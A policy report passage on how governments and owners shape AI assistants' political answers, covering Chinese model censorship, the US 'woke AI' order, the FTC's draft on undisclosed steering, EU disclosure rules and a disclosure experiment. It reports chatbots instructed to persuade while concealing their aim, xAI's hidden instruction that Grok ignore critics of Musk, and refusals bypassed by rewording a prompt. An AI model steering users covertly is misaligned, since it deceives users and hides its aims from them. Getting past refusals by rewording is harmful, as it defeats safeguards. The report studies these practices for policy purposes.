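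Language also made a difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. In a later evaluation with more questions, CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These results can't be compared with DeepSeek's earlier scores.

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI. In its DeepSeek announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", and CAISI did the evaluation under a White House plan to study "adversary" systems. The academic studies support its finding about DeepSeek's political answers, so there is little reason to dismiss it. But CAISI chose Chinese models and Chinese narratives to test, so its results can't show whether American models favour American official positions.

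Beijing's influence also extends to American models. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing when researchers asked in Chinese. The finding comes from Waight and colleagues, who linked the pattern to state-controlled media in the training text. The models' providers had not agreed to follow Chinese content rules, so the Chinese state probably influenced the answers without having any power over the providers.

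### When another company builds on the weights

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of some of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, modify it and build it into a product. Whether the downloaded model still has the political restrictions depends on where the developer put them.

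Some restrictions are in the software around the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics through the company's API in early 2025.

In an example from *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The message probably came from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, which would not affect a company that runs the downloaded weights itself. But restrictions that the developer trained into the weights stay in every copy until someone removes them with further training.

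Researchers disagree about how hard that is. *Guided Intelligence*, published on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. It warns that people in the European Union could plausibly encounter Chinese government narratives this way. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, cites a study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers outside political contexts, so a company that tested only political questions would miss them.

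A test by CTGT, a San Francisco company, had a more reassuring result. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process known as distillation, and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model's was that evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

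Both findings may be right, because training a new model on another's outputs is different from building directly on its weights. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It also sells distilled models and would benefit if companies worried less about distillation, though it does not use Chinese models for its customers. For now, a company that builds on a Chinese model has to test its own version in every language its customers use.

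Customers may not know that a product is built on a Chinese model. In March 2026, critics faulted Cursor, a maker of coding tools, for using Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model. A coding tool rarely gets questions about Taiwan, but a homework helper or news app built the same way might. China's rule on displaying the model's name applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so users elsewhere may see only the name of a local company.

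### The American order on "woke AI"

Trump signed the American order on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) argues that building ideological agendas into models makes their output less accurate. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, and calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive of these ideologies. Trump explained the order by saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025).

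The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favour of dogmas, and forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A company can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results, so the order leaves room for a model with a disclosed political lean.

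Unlike China's rules, the order sets conditions only for government purchases, and it states that Washington should be "hesitant" to regulate models sold privately. It also requires neutrality, whereas the Chinese measures require support for a particular set of political values. But the order's description of neutrality is not itself neutral. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological if incorporated, although informed people disagree about both, and all its examples are of left-leaning bias. A vendor could reasonably conclude that an answer about systemic racism puts its contract at greater risk than one that dismisses the idea.

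The government's concern has some support. Several tests described earlier found that popular models lean left, and users had no easy way to know this. A public agency also has good reason not to buy an AI assistant with a hidden political bias.

### What vendors must show, and what they may withhold

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, told agencies how to apply the order. The guidance repeats the two principles but omits the order's example of a dogma, DEI. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.

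Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. If an agency wants more assurance, it can also request:

- the system prompt, especially its instructions for questions where the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation;
- the kinds of answer that safety filters block;
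- the vendor's tests for political bias and their methods;
- any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules;
- any changes by a reseller that did not develop the model.

Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and may have to pay for removing the model.

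If a vendor offered an agency a product built on Qwen, the item on foreign rules could reveal restrictions like China's. But agencies don't have to request that item, and the guidance does not apply in full to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence. For those models, it only recommends that agencies set up procedures to check them before use.

Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Unlike China's standard, which specifies how many questions a model must refuse, the guidance sets no pass mark for political bias, and each American agency must judge whether the vendor's chosen test was fair. This avoids an official list of correct answers, but two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

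The guidance mainly informs the agency buying the model. Vendors give their documents to the agency, but the guidance does not require the agency to publish them or show them to people who use a government chatbot. Agencies may ask for more documentation when a model will serve the public, but users still depend on the agency's judgement.

### Missouri's letters about Trump

State officials can put pressure on assistants that the federal order doesn't cover. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, someone had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last. Bailey called this deeply misleading, citing the Abraham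 Accords between Israel and several Arab states and Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem.

Bailey demanded that the companies explain whether they had trained their models to treat political viewpoints differently, and that they hand over all internal records on how they select or censor inputs. He relied on Missouri's consumer protection law, on the theory that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral while distorting the facts. In the letters, he also raised the possibility that the companies could lose a federal legal protection for platforms that host other people's content.

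Ranking presidents on antisemitism requires a judgement about which policies and statements matter most, and the ranking alone doesn't show that anyone trained the models to produce it. Consumers would have a real complaint if a company secretly trained its assistant to disparage a politician while advertising it as neutral. Reason, a libertarian magazine, described the companies' supposed offence as failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out a contradiction with another Republican inquiry, in which Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. Bailey was in effect complaining that companies had not censored enough.

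### Whether the public's assistants changed

In China, the regulator reports that companies changed their services to comply. An American provider's changes are much harder to trace to the order or to Missouri's letters. For example, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* covers July to September 2025, just after Trump signed the order, and found that GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time, against 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But these are different models, and OpenAI had other reasons to reduce refusals, so the comparison doesn't show whether the order had any effect. A better test would put the same political questions to dated versions of one assistant and check whether the answers shifted on the subjects that officials had complained about.

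A vendor could comply fully without changing its public assistant, by adding instructions only to the version it sells to agencies. The guidance lists customisable system instructions among the tools that an agency may ask about. If the vendor instead retrained the underlying model, the change would affect everyone who used that model.

An even simpler way for a company to avoid another letter like Bailey's would be to make its assistant decline to rank presidents at all. Many users might welcome that as restraint on a contested issue, but they could not tell whether the company had decided on its own that such rankings were unhelpful or had wanted to placate a state official.

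## The US proposal to treat undisclosed steering as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has proposed treating some undisclosed aims behind an assistant's answers as deception. Its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July, would apply an old ban on deceptive business practices to companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. Unlike the federal purchasing rules, it would cover assistants offered to anyone.

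The FTC is also using the draft to challenge state AI laws. Much of the criticism is about that challenge, but the draft's theory of deception matters more for how AI assistants answer political questions.

### The argument, step by step

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To show deception, the FTC must identify a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers decide about the product. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes that the FTC does not have to show that the company deceived any particular consumer.

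Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Providers represent their systems as aiming at the best output that current technology and resources allow. Some of these representations are explicit, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) reports that the FTC quotes companies' own marketing as evidence. Others are implicit in offering a tool to solve people's problems.
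2. Users reasonably rely on this. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC believes that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that steers its system toward an undisclosed objective departs from what those users expect.
4. The departure is material, because it affects whether people would use the product or trust its answers.
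5. The company is therefore probably deceiving its users.

The FTC's proposal would treat undisclosed steering as deception regardless of the motive. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists several motives the FTC has in mind, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers and the developer's own policy preferences. The FTC makes exceptions for cybersecurity measures and for limits on speech that the Constitution does not protect. It also excuses hallucinations, false statements that models produce by mistake, as a limitation of the technology.

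A company can avoid liability by disclosing its objective. The disclosure must be prominent, and more "persistent and prominent" the further the system departs from what users would expect. A provider could therefore offer an openly conservative or progressive assistant if it made the lean clear enough, but the FTC does not specify any wording or how much disclosure is enough.

### Colorado and the December 2025 order

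The FTC's proposal responds to a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency's chairman to explain when federal law overrides state laws requiring changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which takes effect in revised form on 1 January 2027. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explains the FTC's reasoning. Colorado could hold AI companies liable when their customers' use of a system leads to discrimination, so the companies might alter outputs to protect themselves without telling users. The FTC argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it.

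Colorado's law has little to do with political answers, though. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that it covers automated tools used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It excludes AI systems not intended for such uses, so an assistant that explains rent control would normally fall outside it.

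*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that obeying a state consumer protection law can't be deceptive, and that companies are more likely to violate Section 5 by ignoring such laws. The first claim is slightly too broad, because a company could obey a state law and still lie about how it did so. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, suggests that the FTC may mean only that compliance with state law is no defence against a charge of deception, a much more modest claim that even the joint commenters accept.

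### Steering away from what?

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the technology law firm ZwillGen, disputes the idea that steering moves a model away from accuracy. A model that has only learned to predict text is neither accurate nor neutral. Developers make it more accurate by training and instructing it further, so there is no accurate, untouched version to compare with a steered one.

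The firm also doubts that most questions have a best answer. It asked three assistants to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Neither list is wrong, so the FTC could hardly determine which company gave the worse one.

The FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, according to a passage quoted in *A View from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *A View from DC* also asks what accuracy would be measured against, and suggests that it might mean faithfulness to the training data, even if the data is skewed. The training text of several open models contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so under that definition a left-leaning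 model would, oddly, count as accurate, and a provider that quietly corrected the lean would be steering.

ZwillGen's objection is convincing against a general test of the "best" output, but it matters less when a company has hidden a specific instruction. The FTC could evaluate xAI's instruction that Grok ignore sources critical of Musk by comparing it with what xAI had told users about Grok, without needing a neutral model. ZwillGen similarly recommends that the FTC ask what a company claims about its system and whether the company has evidence for the claim.

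### What providers have promised

The FTC has already brought cases of that kind. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, supports the FTC's view that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cites four recent cases, including one over DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer and one over Workado's claims about how accurately its software detected AI-written text. An investigator can test such claims, but a promise of the best possible answer is much vaguer, and American courts generally treat vague boasts as puffery, which reasonable buyers do not take literally.

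ACT, a trade group for app developers, proposes changes to the statement instead of asking the FTC to drop it. It wants the FTC to judge users' expectations by each product's purpose, audience and disclosures. This seems sensible for political answers, because people who use an assistant sold as a conservative companion expect different answers than ChatGPT users do.

The joint commenters cite the draft's own footnotes against the FTC. The footnotes quote xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic's description of Claude as safe, accurate and secure. The groups argue that companies compete on such differences and that users knowingly choose between them. But the quotations help the FTC at least as much, because neither description would alert a user to a political lean, and a company that advertises truth-seeking has made a promise about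 accuracy.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence because it concerns how rarely people check answers, and people may skip checking because the question is unimportant. The joint commenters note that the FTC cites no survey of what users believe about developers' aims. The experiments described earlier give the FTC's view some support, since most people who used the book chatbot that was told to persuade them reported no bias.

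Materiality is probably the easiest condition to meet. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* explains that the FTC presumes express claims are material, as are claims and omissions about a product's central characteristics. Accuracy is surely a central characteristic of a product that answers questions. The slanted assistant in the eight-week experiment also put some users off, which suggests that steering can affect which product they choose.

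### The free-speech objection

A government agency may have to decide what is accurate before it can punish a company for suppressing accuracy. The joint commenters give an example that few Americans would consider ordinary consumer protection. They imagine the FTC telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, a paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer.

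They also object that the FTC has taken a side. Its examples include a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts and a company that puts "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Under different leadership, the agency could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, bases its objection on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression and rejected the idea that government may rebalance private speech. The ACLU argues that developers make similar choices when they write rules for a model's answers. This extension is plausible, but the decision concerned platforms that arrange other people's posts. The ACLU accepts that the government can regulate AI that makes decisions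 about people, such as software that screens job applicants, because discrimination is conduct and not speech.

These critics also object that the disclosure option might require a company to announce that it puts an ideology ahead of accuracy, which most developers would consider false. US courts are more willing to let the government require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The joint commenters therefore suggest disclosing facts such as the sources of training data or the system prompt. Publishing an existing system prompt does not require a company to describe its own politics. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

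The free-speech objection is strongest when the FTC would have to judge the answer itself, and much weaker when it would have to determine whether a company took money or concealed an instruction that contradicts its advertising. The joint commenters concede that ordinary deception law may apply to a company that secretly designs its product to do something other than what it tells customers.

### The agency's powers and independence

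The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw the statement. It argues that Congress gave the agency power to pursue companies that lie about their products, but not to police AI answers that conflict with a political agenda. It also questions the agency's independence. The law provides for five commissioners, no more than three from one party, but the government has removed two, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The remaining commissioners approved the draft for comment 2–0. In the FTC (2026) announcement, the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

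Congress once cut back the FTC's powers after a 1978 proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes, according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026).

The attempt to override state laws looks especially weak. In a letter sent months before the draft appeared, TechFreedom (2026) argued that the text of Section 5 does not override any state law, and that state consumer laws stand unless they and Section 5 cannot both apply. The joint commenters add that a policy statement has no legal force of its own. They cite a 2010 appeals court decision against the Federal Communications Commission, which had tried to enforce a policy statement on internet access against Comcast. Trump's order separately calls for legislation to override state AI laws, so its drafters apparently knew that a statement might not be enough.

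The FTC can still sue a company that has misled users about its assistant, because Section 5 already allows this without a new policy.

### Paid answers and the older advertising rules

The FTC's announcement describes the problem as "undisclosed ideological objectives", but the reasoning also covers a provider that steers answers for money. The test quoted by ZwillGen is whether a company designed its system to produce "a worse output in service of another objective", and selling a sponsor's books is another objective.

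The FTC also has older rules for hidden commercial influence. Its Endorsement Guides call for clear disclosure when an endorser has a connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect the endorsement's credibility. Under a 2015 policy, the FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format misleads people about whether it is an advertisement. In 2013, FTC staff told search companies to distinguish paid results from other results, including when a voice reads them aloud. A sponsored recommendation within an AI assistant's answer raises much the same problem.

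The ACLU cites the clothing retailer Fashion Nova as an example of the FTC's work on misleading reviews. The agency had accused the company of hiding customer reviews with fewer than four stars. The company allegedly deceived customers by leaving information out, as an assistant could by omitting one side's arguments. The FTC could pursue the case without deciding whether the clothes were good.

These rules are less useful for political influence. The Endorsement Guides cover products, services, brands, companies and industries, so they might apply to an association of builders but not to a candidate. Enforcement also depends on the FTC's priorities. The Consumer Federation of America criticises the FTC for cancelling its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that the group accuses of enabling fake reviews on a large scale.

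### Four hard cases

Suppose a builders' association pays a provider to favour new construction whenever users ask about high rents. If the provider has promised independent answers, as OpenAI has, it has broken an explicit promise. If it has promised nothing, the FTC could rely on its failure to disclose the payment, since Holland & Knight's *The FTC Is Regulating AI* (2023) notes that Section 5 also covers deceptive omissions of material facts. The FTC would have to decide only whether the provider hid the payment, not whether construction lowers rents. A notice naming the sponsor would be a factual disclosure. A paid mention of a candidate is a harder case because the message is political speech with strong constitutional protection. The provider's promise to its users, however, is still a commercial claim.

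An owner's editorial instruction can also break a commercial promise. xAI's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk fits the theory well, because it contradicted the company's description of Grok and xAI disowned it. The July 2025 instructions are a less clear case. xAI published them, though a file on GitHub probably would not meet the FTC's demand for a prominent disclosure. The company could also argue that assuming media bias makes Grok more accurate. To reject that defence, the FTC would have to rule on whether the media are biased, which is the kind of judgement its critics fear. The joint commenters doubt that the agency would try. They wrote in July that the FTC had never investigated xAI over Grok's steering, and that the Defense Department had awarded the company a $200 million contract shortly after the "MechaHitler" posts.

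A safety refusal might fall under one of the FTC's exceptions, but many refusals concern lawful speech. For example, an assistant may decline to recommend a candidate because its provider wants to avoid controversy. Such a refusal is hard to call misleading unless the assistant gives a false reason, because the user can see it and ask elsewhere. This is a reason to doubt that the FTC's test applies, even though the user gets a less helpful answer for the sake of the provider's objective. A deliberately weakened answer is more deceptive, because the user may take it for the best the assistant can do.

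The FTC and its critics disagree most sharply about correcting for biased data. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that the agency thinks companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against specific groups. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition, which worked less well on women and people with darker skin because developers had trained it mostly on white men's faces. Better training data made it more accurate. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

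But a correction can also make a model less accurate, as with the images of popes and Vikings that Trump cited in his order on "woke AI". The FTC could reasonably ask whether a correction brings the output closer to what the user asked for. That test works for faces, where there is a right answer, but works badly for a question such as how far systemic racism explains differences in income, where informed people disagree about the evidence and the terms. The FTC admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

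### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) also responded, asking the FTC to withdraw the statement. Two analysts at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, submitted *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even if the FTC adopts it, a court would have to decide whether a particular company had deceived its users.

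Companies may not wait for that. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, but still advises clients to review their AI tools and disclosures carefully. The joint commenters warn that an investigation is so expensive that the threat of one is enough to change a company's behaviour. A provider that secretly adjusted its assistant's political answers to please the administration would be steering under the FTC's theory.

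## What users must be told: European rules and a test of two disclosures

The FTC's draft would allow a company to steer its assistant's answers if the company disclosed the objective, but it does not specify what the disclosure should contain. Two European laws already require some disclosure. The AI Act requires identity disclosure, which means telling users that they are talking to an AI system, and a separate regulation requires political advertisements to name their sponsor. Neither clearly requires intent disclosure, which means telling users what aim someone has given an AI system, how the system pursues it and on whose behalf.

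Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure on the same persuasive chatbot. Telling people that it was an AI did not noticeably change its effect on their opinions. When people were also told its aim and instructions, that effect fell by about half.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (European Commission, *Article 50*). The rule also covers American and Chinese providers that offer an assistant in the EU. Companies that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

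Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an assistant open to the general public can't rely on the exception, because its users may include children and others who find the difference less obvious. Neither a line in the terms of service nor calling the product an "assistant" is enough, but one prominent notice before the first interaction usually is. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial, legal or health advice. Its examples do not include political questions.

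The Commission hopes the notice will help people decide how much to trust an answer. But most people who open ChatGPT or Grok probably already know they are using an AI, and the notice doesn't disclose whether a sponsor, an owner or a government has influenced the answers.

The guidelines come closer to intent disclosure for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. An agent should disclose whom it is acting for, so OpenAI's Sponsored Agents would probably have to name the advertiser, and a campaign's agent that contacted voters would have to name the campaign. But Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, so a court might not enforce this further disclosure. An agent could also name its client without revealing what the client wants it to achieve.

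Article 50 also covers AI-written text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever uses the AI must disclose that it wrote the text, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission excludes news summaries that a chatbot shows only to the user who requested them, so a private answer about rent control falls outside this rule. Grok's public replies on X may fall within it, since anyone can read them, but the label would reveal only that an AI wrote them.

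### When a paid sentence is a political advertisement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Each political advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as one and names the sponsor, anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election or law it concerns. The label must also show whether the advertiser used personal data to target people. A fuller notice gives the amounts paid, the origin of the money and details of the targeting. In the three months before an election, most sponsors from outside the EU can't buy advertising about it.

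As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, the regulation does not govern AI chatbots as such. But it defines political advertising as publishing a political message "by any means", and its preamble mentions promotion "integrated into content", such as product placement. A paid sentence inside an assistant's answer could therefore count. Suppose again that a builders' association pays a provider to add a sentence in favour of new construction to answers about high rents. Whether the sentence is a political advertisement depends on three conditions:

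1. The message must be political. Almost anything from a party or candidate qualifies, but a builders' association is neither. Its sentence must be "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. If parliament is debating a rent control law, the sentence probably qualifies. If no decision is pending, it may be ordinary promotion of an industry. Regulators have to consider the wording, sponsor, timing, audience and objective.
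2. The message must normally involve payment. In a consultation draft of its guidance on the regulation, the European Commission included benefits in kind, such as discounts and free travel. A provider that gave the builders favourable treatment in exchange for cheap housing data might therefore be covered too.
3. The provider must be more than a neutral intermediary. A platform that only hosts a message is exempt if nobody pays it for that particular message. Here the association pays for exactly that, and the assistant writes the sentence itself.

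If all three conditions hold, the provider has to label the sentence. Labeling is feasible when the sponsor has paid for a sentence, but much harder when the sponsor has paid for an instruction to say little about rent control. The regulation's definition refers to a message, so a regulator would have to decide whether the whole answer counts as one.

OpenAI would have some duties under the regulation even though it bans political advertising. According to the same draft, companies that refuse political advertisements must still ask advertisers to declare whether their advertisements are political.

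American federal rules are narrower. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance, updated its internet advertising rules in 2022 to cover paid messages on another person's website, app or advertising platform. Such a message needs a disclaimer if a political committee pays for it, if it expressly urges people to elect or defeat a federal candidate, or if it asks for campaign contributions. The disclaimer must identify who paid and, where relevant, whether a candidate authorised the message. The rules would plausibly cover a paid sentence in an assistant's answer, but they predate advertising in assistants.

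| Influence on the answer | EU political advertising label | FEC disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| A party pays the provider for a sentence urging votes for its candidate | Required | Probably required in a federal race |
| A builders' association pays for a sentence favouring construction while lawmakers debate rent control | Probably required | Not required if no candidate is mentioned |
| The association pays a website for an article, which an assistant finds and repeats | Probably required on the article, doubtful on the answer | Not required if no candidate is mentioned |
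| The provider's owner orders the same slant without outside payment | Not required | Not required |

In the third case, the EU regulation requires the label to stay on the advertisement when others spread it, but nobody has paid the assistant's provider to do so. In the last case, the regulation applies only its targeting rules to unpaid, in-house work. An instruction like the one that shielded Musk from criticism would therefore need no label under either set of rules.

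### The ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act also bans some manipulation. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only when they aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

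An assistant with hidden instructions to argue about basic income, like the one in the eight-week experiment, might count as deceptive. But a regulator would struggle to show that it impaired anyone's judgement, given how little opinions moved, or that a changed opinion amounted to significant harm. The Act's preamble mainly addresses harm to people's health or finances, and it treats ordinary lawful advertising as acceptable. The case against a chatbot that steered someone in financial distress toward a payday loan would be much stronger.

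The European Commission stresses that a system can comply with Article 50, including its requirement for an AI notice, and still break the ban. It also points to EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading omissions about a service's main characteristics. Like the American rule on deception, that law doesn't require significant harm, so it may be easier to use than the ban against an assistant with a secret sponsor.

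### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They used 60 policy positions on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. They kept that experiment's ratings before and after the conversation, which lasted two to six turns. The survey presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

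The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the earlier experiment's facts-and-evidence prompt, which told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. In trial runs, the model's safeguards led it to refuse half the time to argue for a flat tax that would raise taxes for people on lower incomes, but slightly rewording the position was enough to end the refusals.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups that differed only in the survey page they saw. The chatbot's server received no information about the groups, so the chatbot could not adapt to what participants had read.

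| Group | What participants saw | Participants | Average shift toward the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the chatbot as an AI | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent | The same card with the chatbot's aim, its method, its order to conceal the aim and part of its actual instructions; a banner stating that it "is instructed to change your opinion" | 497 | 6.3 points |

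A small study can miss a real difference, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. Before collecting data, they set the limit for such a difference at 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for starting opinions, they estimated that the AI label changed the shift in opinion by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.0 points less to 2.1 points more. The whole interval lies inside the limit, so the two groups count as equivalent. The limit is fairly generous, at more than a quarter of the chatbot's effect, but the interval is much narrower.

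People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it, but it gave them information they already had. Even in the group without a label, 98% recognised that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label.

The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The researchers estimated a reduction for each of the 60 positions, and the reduction was similar in the more and less persuadable halves.

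The researchers explain the result through persuasion knowledge, people's understanding of when and how others are trying to influence them. According to Friestad and Wright's 1994 theory, people who recognise a persuasion attempt process it more critically. On seven-point scales, participants who read the chatbot's aim scored 0.71 points higher for awareness of persuasion than those who saw only the AI label, and 0.49 points higher for arguing back in their heads. About 15.5% of the participants who read the aim openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, roughly twice the share in the other groups. That group was not significantly angrier. The pattern fits the theory, but the researchers measured these reactions after the opinions, so they can't show that awareness caused the smaller shift.

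The intent disclosure also harmed the sponsor's reputation. Participants who saw it rated the campaign's methods as 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale and scored 0.35 points higher on a scale measuring distrust of the organisation and support for holding it accountable. The AI label alone had no such effect. Because disclosing intent makes the chatbot less persuasive as well, sponsors have two reasons not to do it voluntarily. A government that openly used a chatbot to explain a health policy might face the same effects.

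The information people resisted was mostly true. An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, a much higher share than for GPT-4o with the same prompt in the earlier British experiment. Some extra resistance is reasonable, because a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead. But a disclosure may also lead people to dismiss evidence that should have changed their minds.

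Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list several limits. They tested one model and one style of persuasion, in one country, on positions they had selected because people could be persuaded on them. The card disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal the aim all at once, so their effects can't be separated. Participants also had to complete two turns, whereas people who learn a real campaign's aim could leave at once.

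### Why the "Sponsored" label did less

In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels only slightly reduced how often people chose sponsored books, if at all. The two experiments differed in more than the wording of the disclosure.

| | Book experiment | British political experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the disclosure revealed | That the chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | Which position the chatbot would argue for, how, and that it had orders to hide its aim |
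| Outcome | Choice of one book | Change in an opinion on a 100-point scale |
| Stakes | A free book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40 | No reward for either opinion; average importance of the issue 43 out of 100 |

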